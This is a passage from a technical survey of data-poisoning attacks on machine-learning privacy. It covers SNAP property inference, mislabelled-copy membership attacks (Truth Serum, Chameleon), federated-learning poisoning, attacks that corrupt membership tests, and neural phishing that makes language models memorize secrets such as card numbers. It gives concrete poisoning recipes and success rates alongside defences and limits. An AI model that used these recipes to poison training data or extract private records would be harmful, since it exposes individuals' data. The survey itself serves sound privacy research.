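A predicted label changes only when the poison outweighs the honest records, but any amount of poison shifts the model's confidence. In the earlier illustration, suppose the attacker adds 10 emails instead of 100. The best answer for a negative email is now "not spam" whether 15% or 25% of the honest emails are negative, but the probability of spam is about 25% in the first case and 23% in the second. *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) bases its attack on this difference.

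They work with the logit, the logarithm of the chosen label's probability divided by the other label's probability. The attacker takes records with the property that normally carry the other label and changes their label. If φ is the logit on such a record without poisoning, the logit afterwards is

φ̃ = log[r + e^φ(1 + r)], where r = p / (π(1 − p)t)

Here π is the share of clean records that have both the property and the other label, so r is the number of poisoned records for each clean record they contradict. A rarer property gives a larger r and a bigger shift. The formula assumes that the model's confidence matches the true probabilities in its training data.

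The attacker trains up to four shadow models for each of the two candidate shares and queries them with many records that have the property. The logits for each share roughly follow a bell curve, and the attacker sets a threshold between the two curves. If most of the victim model's logits are above the threshold, the attacker concludes that the property has the smaller share. This takes few shadow models because each one supplies many logits, whereas for a meta-classifier each model is only one example.

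On the larger of the two census datasets tested, when 3% of the training data was poisoned, SNAP correctly distinguished training sets with 30% women from those with 50% women 91% of the time. The earlier attack's accuracy was 57%, and the paper highlights this 34-point gain. SNAP was also 56.5 times as fast, taking 13.6 seconds compared with 768.2 for the earlier attack.

SNAP's gain in accuracy over the earlier attack may depend heavily on the set-up. Chaudhari and colleagues had to rebuild the earlier attack, with its authors' help, because the code was not public. Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy with the same amount of poison, though for distinguishing training sets with 40% women from those with 60%. SNAP also used confidences, while the earlier attack used only labels. When Chaudhari and colleagues restricted SNAP to labels, it was still more accurate on all four properties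 they tried, by 3 to 38 points.

SNAP needs much less poison for small groups. With 0.4% poison, an attacker could tell with 96% accuracy whether 1% or 3.5% of the people in a dataset were women who work in sales. The attacker can also study a larger group by poisoning only a small part of it. Telling whether 15% or 30% of people were white men with 90% accuracy took 5% poison, but only 1% when the attacker poisoned just the white men who had never married. This works if the proportion of white men who never married is about the same whether white men are common or rare in the data.

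SNAP can also test whether a dataset contains anyone from a particular group. If it contains nobody from the group, no clean records counteract the poison, so a few poisoned records are enough. With eight, the attack was right at least 95% of the time for three groups. One of these was people born in Germany, who made up 0.1% of the data when present. Without poison, the attack's accuracy was between 29% and 62%. A group can be as small as one person, and Tramèr and colleagues had already used mislabelled records to attack individuals.

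An attacker with no candidate shares in mind can search for the true one. The attacker starts with a guess of 50%, trains two shadow models on data with that share, and compares their logits with the victim's. The attacker then guesses higher or lower, halving the remaining range each time, and trains at most 12 shadow models in total.

| Property | True share | Estimate without poison | Estimate with 1% poison | Estimate with 5% poison |
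|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in construction | 3.0% | 32.6% | 3.1% | not reported |
| Black | 10.2% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| White man | 43.0% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 45.0% |
| Woman | 52.1% | 30.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The estimates for small groups are impressive, but those for large groups are less convincing because their true shares are close to 50%, where the search begins.

### Tampered base models and language models

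An attacker who publishes a base model can learn about a dataset without contributing to it. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023) tampered with image models that turn a photograph into a list of numbers. The victim leaves the tampered model fixed and trains new layers on top. Tian and colleagues made some of the numbers zero unless the photograph had a chosen property, such as showing a particular person. The gradient of each weight in the first new layer is an error signal multiplied by the number that feeds into that weight, so the weight doesn't change when the number is zero.

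After training, an attacker who can read the model's weights checks whether the weights connected to those numbers have changed from their starting values. An attacker who doesn't know the starting values looks for unusually large variation among these weights instead. An attacker who can only query the model examines its confidence on photographs that have the property.

Tian and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a model trained on data with the property than to one trained on data without it. Guessing gives 0.5. When 10 of the victim's 10,000 photographs had the property, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.59 for ordinary base models and between 0.89 and 1 for tampered ones. The tampering reduced accuracy by less than 0.9%. However, the attacker has to predict which layers the victim will leave fixed.

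An attacker may be able to learn overall facts about a language model's training data without poisoning it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, with 30%, 50% or 70% female patients. They prompted each model with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", sampled thousands of continuations, and counted how many had a female patient. For a Llama 3 model trained on the whole conversation, the estimated share of female patients was off by about 1 percentage point on average. The model had learned to write patients' messages, with roughly the same share from women as in the training data.

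The error rose to about 14 points when training covered only the doctors' replies, which seldom mention the patient's sex. A stronger attack cut the error to about 9 points by comparing word frequencies with those of 35 or more shadow models. Neither attack uses poisoning, though it might help most in this setting. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) describe these two as the only attacks so far shown to work on language models.

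### Why differential privacy does not hide aggregates

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record. In the email illustration, moving from 15% negative emails to 25% means changing 90 of the 900 honest ones. If one change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, then 90 changes can multiply it by up to e^(90ε). Even at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting, this limit is about 8,000, so the guarantee is useless here. Differential privacy still helps when the secret is whether one or two people are in the data.

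Differential privacy is designed to let people publish accurate statistics about a population without exposing any member of it, and the share of negative emails is such a statistic. Chase and colleagues also argue from their theorem that a private training method could stop the attack only by making the model less accurate.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested SNAP on models trained with a private version of Adam, a common training algorithm. SNAP distinguished training sets with 10% Black people from those with 25% every time at ε = 8, 4 and 2, and 98% of the time at ε = 1. Its accuracy on the share of white men was 90% at ε = 2 and 75% at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the model was nearly useless for white men, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.07.

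Other defences try to change the proportion that the attacker sees. The 2026 study by Huang and colleagues gave fine-tuned models further training to write as male and female patients equally often. With one method, the error of the sampling attack rose from 3.5 points to 17.4, while the model's answers stayed about as good. The error of the word-frequency attack rose only from 3.3 points to 6.9. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes further training on data with the opposite mix, with a fairness penalty. For these defences, the model's owner has to know which property to hide, but a poisoner can choose any property that sample records can represent.

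### How realistic the poisoning rates are

A poisoning rate of 10% is feasible when ten companies pool equal amounts of data, since each contributes 10%. The attack is much less practical on data collected from millions of people. The formula for t* does not include the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned records has to grow with the dataset. Even SNAP's 0.4% would require 4,000 poisoned records in a dataset of a million. The test for whether a small group is present is the most plausible threat from an outsider, since eight poisoned records were enough.

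The attacker's other advantages may be harder to get in practice. Chaudhari and colleagues split each dataset in half and gave one half to the attacker for training shadow models. A rival company might have similar data, but probably not such a close match. The attacker must also know how the victim trains the model and choose the property before training begins. However, the poisoner and the person who queries the model can be different people. In *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) treat them as separate parties who could work together.

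Chase and colleagues concede that someone who inspects the training data could notice the poison. A hundred negative emails from one company, all marked as spam, would look odd. Limiting the number of queries would probably be a weaker defense, because the SNAP attack reached 92% accuracy on one property with only 100 queries and 5% of the training data poisoned.

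## Poisoning that exposes individual people's records (from 2022)

In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues showed that poisoning can expose ordinary records to membership inference, which most researchers had believed mainly threatened outliers. An ordinary record makes little difference to a model when many others resemble it. The easy targets in CIFAR-10, for example, include a photograph of a bird labelled as a cat. But whether a record is an outlier depends on the records around it, so an attacker who adds a few well-chosen records to the training data can often turn an ordinary one into an outlier.

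An attacker needs more poisoned records to learn a fact about the whole dataset as it grows, but a handful can be enough to make one person's record stand out.

### The inference game with poisoning

Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the owner of the data. Both know the training method and the kind of data involved.

1. The challenger draws a dataset D and picks a secret target z from a set U of possibilities.
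2. The attacker, who knows U but not z, sends the challenger some poisoned records.
3. The challenger trains a model on D, the poisoned records and z together.
4. The attacker queries the finished model and guesses z.

The choice of U determines the kind of attack. For membership inference, U has two elements, a particular record and an empty element that stands for no record. For attribute inference, U contains one version of a record for each possible value of the unknown field. For data extraction, U contains every possible value of a secret, such as all six-digit numbers.

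Without the second step, this is the ordinary game for attacks on a finished model. In that step, the attacker adds data once, before training, and has no further part in training. This attacker is therefore much weaker than one who writes malicious training code. The game doesn't require the poisoned records to look harmless.

### Why adding copies of the target fails

Adding many copies of a photograph to the training data does not help an attacker find out whether the owner's data already included it. The model will memorize the photograph and classify it correctly and with great confidence either way.

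The attacker needs the target to have influence, meaning that the model should behave as differently as possible when trained with and without it. Feldman's formula measures memorization as the difference between two probabilities, one with the target in the training data and one without it. Adding copies of the target pushes both probabilities towards 1, so the difference shrinks towards zero.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how altered copies of an image affect membership inference on CIFAR-10. They scored how well an attack distinguishes images in the training data from those outside it, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1. For the more vulnerable images, adding eight slightly altered copies with the correct label cut the score from 0.55 to 0.11. Adding copies with a wrong label raised it by 0.24, which independently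 confirms the attack designed by Tramèr and colleagues.

### A perfect attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier

The clearest case of influence is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training data. To classify a point x, it finds the k stored points closest to x and outputs the most common label among them.

Suppose k = 5 and the attacker wants to know whether the record x, with correct label y, is in the data. The attacker adds four exact copies of x, two with the label y and two with a wrong label y′. The attacker also adds a slightly different record, x′, with the label y′, chosen to be closer to x than any honest record except the target. After training, the attacker asks the classifier to label x.

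| Is the target in the data? | The five nearest points | Votes for y | Votes for y′ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The target and the four copies | 3 | 2 | y |
| No | The four copies and x′ | 2 | 3 | y′ |

The target's vote breaks the tie, so the attacker is always right. The same construction works for any odd k, with (k − 1)/2 copies for each label.

For some records, no attacker could succeed without the poison. If x lies in the middle of a large cluster of points with the same label, deleting it changes none of the classifier's predictions, so even with unlimited queries the attacker could only guess whether x was in the training set.

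Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for certain records in linear support vector machines. These classifiers draw a boundary that depends only on the training points nearest to it, and the model file contains those points. Poisoning can therefore expose the data itself to anyone with the file. In a test with 2,000 pictures of clothing, adding 200 mislabelled ones raised the number of original pictures in the file from 121 to 512.

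### Mislabelling the target

Neural networks have no exact tie to break, and their training is partly random. To find the best possible poison, an attacker would have to compare the range of models that training could produce with the target in the data to the range it could produce without it. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the attacker adds several copies of the target x, all with the same wrong label.

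With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, training on an example pushes up the model's score for that label with a strength of 1 − p. If the model is already 99.99% sure that a picture shows a ship, one more correctly labelled copy pushes with a strength of 0.0001. If mislabelled copies have lowered the model's confidence in the correct label to 2%, the genuine record pushes with a strength of 0.98, which is 9,800 times as strong.

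To detect the effect, the attacker uses LiRA and adds the same poison to every shadow model. The attacker converts each model's confidence in the correct label to a logit, s = log(p / (1 − p)), and fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the target and another to those that didn't. The attacker then computes the same number for the victim's model and takes the ratio

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

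where N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. A large Λ means that s is much more typical of models that trained on the target.

Without poisoning, models gave the correct label for one test image, a ship, a probability of 99.99–100% if they had trained on the correctly labelled image and 99.98–100% if they hadn't, so the two ranges almost completely overlapped. With 16 mislabelled copies of the ship added to the training data, the ranges fell to 0.4–28.5% and 0–2.4%, so any probability above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the correctly labelled image.

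### Results on ordinary images

Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 random images in CIFAR-10. Without poisoning, the attack found 7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, it found about 12% with one mislabelled copy of each target and 59% with eight. Poisoning also reduced the false-positive rate at which the attack found half the members from 24% to 0.05%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, poisoning raised the share found from 22% to 69%.

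Poisoning increased the risk most for the records that had seemed safest. For the 5% of images that were hardest to attack, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. For the 5% that were easiest to attack, LiRA already found 73% without poisoning, and poisoning made little difference. A privacy audit that tests only typical records could therefore greatly underestimate the risk once someone has poisoned the data.

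Eight poisoned copies of one image make up about 0.03% of the training set, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 images at once to save computation. With 16 copies of each, they used 4,000 mislabelled images, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. A repeat with 50 targets gave similar attack results. The attack has to target particular people. To test all 100,000 adults in a town, an attacker would need 800,000 poisoned records, so the attack suits someone who wants to know about one employee or patient.

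### How much the attacker needs to know

Training shadow models often takes more compute than any other part of a membership attack. LiRA needs them because a confidence of 99.98% may be high for one image and low for another. Poisoning removes most of this variation by lowering the model's confidence in every target to a similar range. With 16 mislabelled copies, an attacker who applied one threshold to every image, without shadow models, found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.1% of members without poisoning. This may matter more in practice than the higher scores, since adding a few records to a large model's training data could be much easier than training even one imitation of the model.

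The choice of wrong label hardly matters, as long as every poisoned copy of the record has the same one. A random wrong label worked slightly better than the most or least plausible one. But when Tramèr and colleagues gave each of four copies a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison. The model learned to spread its confidence almost evenly over the categories, and including the genuine record in the training data barely changed that.

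The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the record. Tramèr and colleagues paired each target with the most similar other image in the dataset, often the same kind of object from a different angle, and let the attacker poison and query using only that image. With four mislabelled copies, the share of members found fell by a factor of less than 1.6. When the attacker did have the exact image, rotating or shifting the mislabelled copies or adding noise to them weakened the attack.

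### Poisoning half the dataset to expose everyone else

An attacker can try to expose all the honest records at once, without targeting anyone in particular, but this takes much more poisoned data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a few hospitals that train a model together, one of which wants to know whose records the others hold. In their test on CIFAR-10, each of two parties supplied 12,500 images, and the malicious one gave all its images the same label. Each honest image from another category then conflicted with a large part of the data and became something of an outlier.

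At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 16% of the honest party's members, up from 9%. The false-positive rate needed to find half of them fell from 24% to 3%. Among the safest 5% of images, the attack found only 3.7% of members, while the attack aimed at particular images found 43%.

Anyone who looked at the joint dataset would notice that half of it had one label. But hospitals that don't want to show each other their records may use secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that compute a joint result while hiding every party's input. These protocols guarantee that nobody learns more than the result reveals. If two millionaires use one to find out who is richer, each learns one bit. But nobody knows how to bound how much a trained neural network reveals, and the malicious hospital can increase that amount without breaking the protocol, because it chooses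 its own input.

### Inferring an unknown field

Attribute inference works in much the same way. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a person's census record except the person's sex. Let x⁰ and x¹ be the two possible versions of the record, and let y be the label that the model predicts, which here is whether the person earns more than $50,000. The attacker computes

d = ℓ(f(x⁰), y) − ℓ(f(x¹), y)

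A high value of d suggests that the model trained on x¹, because its loss on that version is lower. The attacker compares d with the values from shadow models trained on each version. To increase the difference, the attacker adds equal numbers of copies of x⁰ and x¹, all with the wrong income label. The model's loss is then high on both versions, and the genuine record lowers it mainly on the version that matches that record.

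Tramèr and colleagues tested this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 US census records. When only 0.1% of men were mistaken for women, an earlier attack without poison identified 1% of women, and the new attack with 16 poisoned copies identified 30%. When the unknown field was marital status, the share of unmarried people identified rose from 4% to 18%.

Because a person's sex can be partly predicted from their job and marital status, Tramèr and colleagues compared these results with guesses made without the victim's model. They trained a separate model on other people's records to guess the missing field from the other fields. This statistical guess did better than the attack without poison, so the unpoisoned model seems to have revealed nothing about these individuals beyond what general statistics would suggest. With four or more poisoned copies, the attack on sex beat the statistical guess.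 The attack on marital status did so only at low false-positive rates, and above 5% the statistical guess was better than every attack on that field.

### Poison with correct labels

Eight copies of a photograph with the same wrong label would look suspicious to anyone who checked the data. In many projects, outsiders also can't choose labels, because the owner collects pictures from the web and hires people to label them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) designed poison for this case in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*. Their attack exposes the members of a whole category, such as every picture of an aeroplane, so the attacker doesn't need to know any particular record.

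In the first version of the attack, the attacker takes other pictures of aeroplanes and labels each as something else. To tell the correctly labelled aeroplanes from these, the model has to learn details of individual pictures, which makes it overfit in that category.

The version with correct labels relies on the same common shortcut as the attack by Tian and colleagues. The victim leaves a pretrained network fixed and trains only a small classifier on the numbers it produces, called features. The attacker starts with, say, a picture of a cat, x, and a picture of an aeroplane, x_base, and looks for an altered cat x′ that solves

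minimize ‖g(x′) − g(x_base)‖, with every pixel of x′ within 16/255 of the same pixel in x

where g is the pretrained network. The result still looks like a cat, so a human labels it as one, but its features are close to those of the aeroplane. The classifier on top therefore receives what amounts to a mislabelled aeroplane.

The table gives results for one pretrained network, ResNet50, on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 clean images and 1,000 poisoned ones.

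| How the victim trains | Measure | No poison | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network left fixed | AUC | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | Members found at 1% false positives | 1.1% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Pretrained network trained further | AUC | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| | Members found at 1% false positives | 1.3% | 13.4% | 1.3% |

The poison with correct labels greatly improves the attack on average, but it hardly helps the attacker identify any one member with confidence. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues used a simple attack without shadow models for these tests, though they report that poison also helped a stronger attack. The effect disappears when the victim trains the pretrained network further, because the small pixel changes no longer produce the intended features. The attacker also has to know which pretrained network the victim uses.

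Even wrong labels had little effect when the attacker's pictures came from another dataset. The AUC rose by at most 0.066, and in two of the ten cases it fell slightly. Unnoticeable poison is therefore possible, but in these tests it was much weaker than obvious poison.

### When the model returns only a label

An attacker may see only a model's decision, such as whether a bank has approved a loan. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) tested adding mislabelled copies of the target in this setting, and the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% fell to zero because the poison was too strong. In the ship example, confidence in the correct label was at most 2.4% for non-members and 28.5% for members, a clear gap for an attacker who can see those figures. But some other label probably wins in both cases, so the model gives the same wrong answer whether or not the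 ship was in its training data.

An attacker who sees only labels needs just enough poison that models trained without the target image misclassify it, while models trained with it still classify it correctly. The right amount varies by image, so Chameleon finds it by trial. The attacker trains eight shadow models without the target and checks their average confidence in the correct label. If it is above 15%, the attacker adds one mislabelled copy of the target and trains the models again. The attacker doesn't need to train models with the target at this stage, because their confidence falls more slowly as poison is added.

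One label per target image gives only a yes or a no, so the attacker also queries 64 altered versions of the image, such as flipped or cropped ones, which the poison affects in nearly the same way. The attacker uses the share that the model gets wrong as a substitute for the model's confidence.

| Dataset | Average poisoned copies per target | Best earlier attack, members found at 1% false positives | Chameleon at 1% | Chameleon at 0.1% |
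|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3.5 | 1.1% | 11.4% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 22.8% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 3.6% | 52.5% | 29.6% |

The average for CIFAR-100 is below one because many of its images need no poison. Models that haven't trained on them already misclassify them. An attack that added the same number of copies for every CIFAR-10 target found at most 8.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so most of Chameleon's advantage comes from adjusting the number for each target.

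Hiding the confidence scores still gives some protection. Using those scores and eight mislabelled copies of each target, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues found 91.4% of members in CIFAR-10 at the same false-positive rate, about four times as many as Chameleon, which uses only labels. Older label-only attacks without poisoning found so few members that a company might have thought labels alone were safe to release.

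### Limiting the influence of each record

Since these attacks work by increasing one record's influence, an obvious defence is to limit that influence. Tramèr and colleagues tried loss clipping, which scales down any example's loss that exceeds a limit C before the gradient is computed. If the model gives a genuine record's correct label 2% confidence, the record's loss is about 3.9. With C = 1, clipping reduces that loss, and the record's effect on the weights, to about a quarter of its original size.

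Clipping worked well against mislabelled copies. One copy still helped the attacker slightly, but adding more made the attack less successful than using no poison, because the genuine record could no longer counteract them enough. The attack without poison was almost as successful as before, so clipping at this level only removes the extra advantage from poisoning. It also had no effect on the attack that poisons half the dataset.

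Lowering the limit to C = 0.001 made the ordinary attack little better than guessing. But at that limit, mislabelled copies again improved the attack, by up to a factor of three. The model's accuracy also fell from 91% to 87%.

Chen and colleagues had more success with ordinary regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights. On CIFAR-10, it reduced their simple attack's AUC to about 0.52 with either kind of poison. The ResNet50 model still classified about 80% of images correctly, compared with 85% without any poison or defence. However, the defence may not stop a stronger attack such as LiRA.

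DP-SGD stopped Chameleon completely at ε = 4, but the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.3% to 49.4%. Even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, the share of training-set members that the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate dropped from 22.6% to 6.1%.

### Later tests in shared training and language models

The experiments from 2022 and 2023 used image classifiers and tables of personal data, all tiny by 2026 standards. Later work has extended the idea in two directions.

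Poisoning can expose individual records in federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only gradients to a server, which combines them to update a shared model. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which malicious participants can act in every round to find out whether an honest participant holds a target record. They send gradients that teach the model a wrong label for the target. If an honest participant holds the target with its correct label, that participant's gradients counteract the poisoning, and the attacker sees that the model still classifies the target correctly. To avoid filters that discard unusual gradients, the attacker mixes in gradients from correctly labelled data until the result differs in direction from the honest gradients no more than they differ from one another.

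On CIFAR-10, this attack guessed membership correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for an attacker who only watched. A filter that Mo and colleagues designed against the attack reduced its accuracy to 71.3%. These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. They come from the most successful round of training, which a real attacker couldn't identify, and they give average accuracy instead of the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. The main tests also let the attacker see the honest participants' gradients. Without those gradients, accuracy on a set of Texas hospital records fell from 89.7% to 84.3% when the server simply averaged the gradients it received.

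Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that poisoned text helps an attacker extract planted secrets from small language models. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) showed that tampering with the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model before fine-tuning increases membership leakage. The results on images are a poor guide to how exposed an ordinary record in a pretraining corpus would be, because membership inference is much harder there even without poisoning. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested LiRA on models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

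Copies of a target hide it from attacks on classifiers, but not necessarily from attacks on language models. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the same news articles in two ways, always including paraphrases of each target article. When the model was trained to sort articles by topic, an attack could hardly tell whether the exact article was also in the data, with an AUC of 0.53. When it was trained to predict the text, the attack's AUC was 1.00. A classifier has little more to learn from an article once it can sort the paraphrases correctly, but a language model can keep lowering its loss on the exact sequence of words.

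### Poison that makes membership tests wrong

Membership tests also have uses besides attacking privacy. A novelist might use one to show that a company trained a model on her books, or an auditor might check that a dataset included a minority group. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, studied attackers who poison the data so that these tests give wrong answers. In their three-player game, the attacker poisons the data, the challenger trains the model, and an arbiter, who stands for a judge or auditor, runs the test. The attacker wins if the test is wrong.

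What counts as a member isn't obvious for text, since a corpus may contain a close paraphrase of a passage. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore allow a looser definition, under which a passage is a member if the data includes anything sufficiently similar, such as a text that shares seven tokens in a row. To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a similar text and changes it token by token until it no longer counts as similar, while keeping the model's internal response to it close to its response to the original. To hide a member, the attacker changes an unrelated text until it barely counts as similar.

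They prove that accurate tests are especially vulnerable. Let A be a test's advantage over guessing, added up over all possible thresholds. Then

A(without poison) + A(with poison) ≤ δ*

where δ* measures how imperfectly the poison imitates the text it replaces. If the imitation is nearly perfect, δ* is close to zero, so a test that does well on clean data must do correspondingly worse than guessing on poisoned data.

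The experiments fine-tuned a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 test passages. The attack needed one poisoned text to hide a member of the training set and ten to fake one. The table shows the AUC of the most accurate test, which compares the model's loss with another model's.

| What counts as the same text | AUC without poison | AUC with poison |
|---|---|---|
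| Seven tokens in a row in common | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Similar meaning | 0.632 | 0.281 |
| Few edits apart | 0.642 | 0.337 |
| Exact match | 0.625 | 0.022 |

Pooling evidence from many passages to test the whole dataset didn't help. Under the seven-token definition, the test gave the wrong answer for both members and non-members, and did so with high statistical confidence for non-members.

The part of the attack that hides members is less worrying than it sounds, because the attacker replaces the original passage with one that only shares seven tokens with it. The original is then no longer in the data, and many people would say the test is right to report it as absent. The attacker must also be able to replace records, not just add them. Faking a member is more realistic, and it can happen without an attacker. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which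 appear on several sites with small changes. When they set a LiRA test to a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flagged as members 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the data but had a near-duplicate in it.

Poison can make membership tests much better or much worse, depending on whether the tester knows about it. The attacker in *Truth Serum* puts the same poison into every shadow model's training data, and so knows what to expect from the victim's model whether or not it was trained on the target record. A tester who doesn't know what else is in the data compares the model against the wrong baseline. Liu and colleagues measured how much of this knowledge a tester needs, using groups of eight near-duplicates and a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate. The actual rate was 70% when the shadow models' training data included one of the eight, 19% with two, and 6% with four.

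## Poisoned text that makes language models memorize other people's secrets (from 2022)

Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Language models can leak much more, because the text they generate may include a card number or password from that data. An attacker can make this more likely by adding their own text before or during training. Four attacks published between 2022 and 2026 work this way. They differ most in how much the attacker must know about the words around the secret.

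### Measuring a leak in bits

Researchers usually test these attacks with canaries. To see how well a model has memorized one, they list every value the secret could take, sort the list by how probable the model finds each value, and look up the position of the true one. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) turned this position, or rank, into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

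A six-digit number has a million possible values, so its exposure runs from 0 bits, when the true value ranks last, to about 19.9 bits, when it ranks first. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. If the model has memorized nothing, the secret is on average about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit, as Jagielski (2023) points out in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*.

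Exposure is easy to misread. With an exposure of ten bits, an attacker needs about 1,000 guesses to find a six-digit number but about a billion to find a twelve-digit one. Even when exposure is high, the model may not write the secret when prompted, because the true number can be more probable than any other number but less probable than some other continuation. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning data, measures exposure and recovery separately.

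### Poisoning the text before and after a secret

Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text with added canaries. Each canary was a passage of 125 tokens, or about 500 characters, followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knows the passage and can look up the probability of each of the million possible endings.

Without poisoning, ranking the endings by probability gave an average exposure of only 3.1 bits, which is less than one digit's worth of information. Numbers such as 123456 are probable in any language model, so they came ahead of the true secret. The attacker can correct for this with shadow models that have never seen the canary:

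score(c) = log f(p + c) − average of log g(p + c) over the shadow models g

Here f is the victim's model, p is the passage and c is a candidate number. The true secret scores well because only the victim's model assigns it an unusually high probability. Two shadow models raised the exposure to 7.1 bits, and adding more raised it to 7.4.

In suffix poisoning, the attacker knows the passage but can't change it, so they add copies of it to the training data with a wrong ending, such as a string of zeros. As with mislabelled images, this makes the genuine record stand out. With 64 copies, about 0.3% of the training data, exposure rose from 7.4 bits to 9.2. Ending every copy with the same random number raised exposure only to 8.3 bits. Giving each copy a different random ending made the attack worse than no poison at all, as varied wrong labels did for images.

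In prefix poisoning, the attacker chooses the passage that comes before the secret. The attacker might write the template that people fill in with their details or, if the training data joins messages in order, send someone a message just before that person types a password. Secrets leaked more when they followed source code, random tokens or deliberately improbable text. Passages that were in another language or easy to predict didn't help.

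An attacker who used both methods reached 11.4 bits. The median number of guesses fell 39-fold, from 9,018 to 230. That could still be too many if a service locks an account after a few wrong attempts. Within 100 guesses, the attacker found 42% of the secrets, up from 10% without poison.

Poisoning helped only when the attacker knew more than eight tokens, or about six English words, immediately before the secret. As with images, shadow models are useful but not essential. Poisoning without them raised exposure from 3.1 bits to 7.3, almost exactly what shadow models achieved without poisoning.

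### Teaching a model to memorize secrets it has not yet seen

It is hard for an attacker to know the exact words before a stranger's card number. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) presented an attack, neural phishing, that no longer requires this knowledge. The attacker sees only the text that the model generates, not the probabilities. The attack has three phases.

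1. The attacker adds a few dozen short, harmless-looking texts to the pretraining data. One might be a biography followed by "social security number is not:" and some made-up digits.
2. A company fine-tunes the model on private data that contains a real secret. The attacker has no influence over this phase.
3. The attacker prompts the finished model with text like the words that came before the secret, and the model may complete it with the secret itself.

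The attacker needs only a vague idea of the text that comes before the secret. For example, an attacker who expects the secret to follow a description of a user can ask a chatbot for a biography of Alexander Hamilton and use that as poison.

Most of the tests used a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family, whose developers publish copies saved throughout pretraining. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned it on Enron emails and planted a secret 12-digit number, usually twice, 100 training steps apart. In most tests they also added the poison during fine-tuning, shortly before the secret. They tested poisoned pretraining separately. They trained at least 100 models for each setting and counted a success only if the model wrote all 12 digits correctly.

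Without poison, they never recovered the secret. With 50 poisoned texts made from random sentences, they recovered it about 10% of the time. The Hamilton biography raised this to 40%. An attacker who knew the exact text before the secret succeeded about two-thirds of the time with only 25 poisoned texts. The biographies most similar to the victim's text by two standard measures did no better than the least similar one, so it isn't clear what makes a good poison.

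The poison puts the word "not" before its made-up digits because, without it, a model trained on the same digits too often memorized them and repeated them in place of the secret. With "not" added, the success rate kept rising up to 500 poisoned texts.

The attacker doesn't need the exact context to extract the secret either. Panda and colleagues changed details in the prompt, such as the person's name, age and employer, and the success rate went up. This suggests the model had linked the secret to a general kind of text rather than one fixed sequence of words. In the most favourable settings, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time.

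#### Model size, duplication and delay

The attack succeeded more often as model size increased from 1.4 to 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters. With enough poison, it also succeeded more often on a model that had finished pretraining than on one about a third of the way through. Panda and colleagues think a model that already predicts ordinary text well has less to learn from that text and memorizes the secret faster. If so, larger models would be more vulnerable, though the team tested none above 6.9 billion parameters.

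A second copy of the secret raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, often more than doubling it. For 21-digit secrets, the rate was at most 1% with one copy and nearly 20% with two. The standard tests used two copies, so their results are a poor guide to secrets that occur only once.

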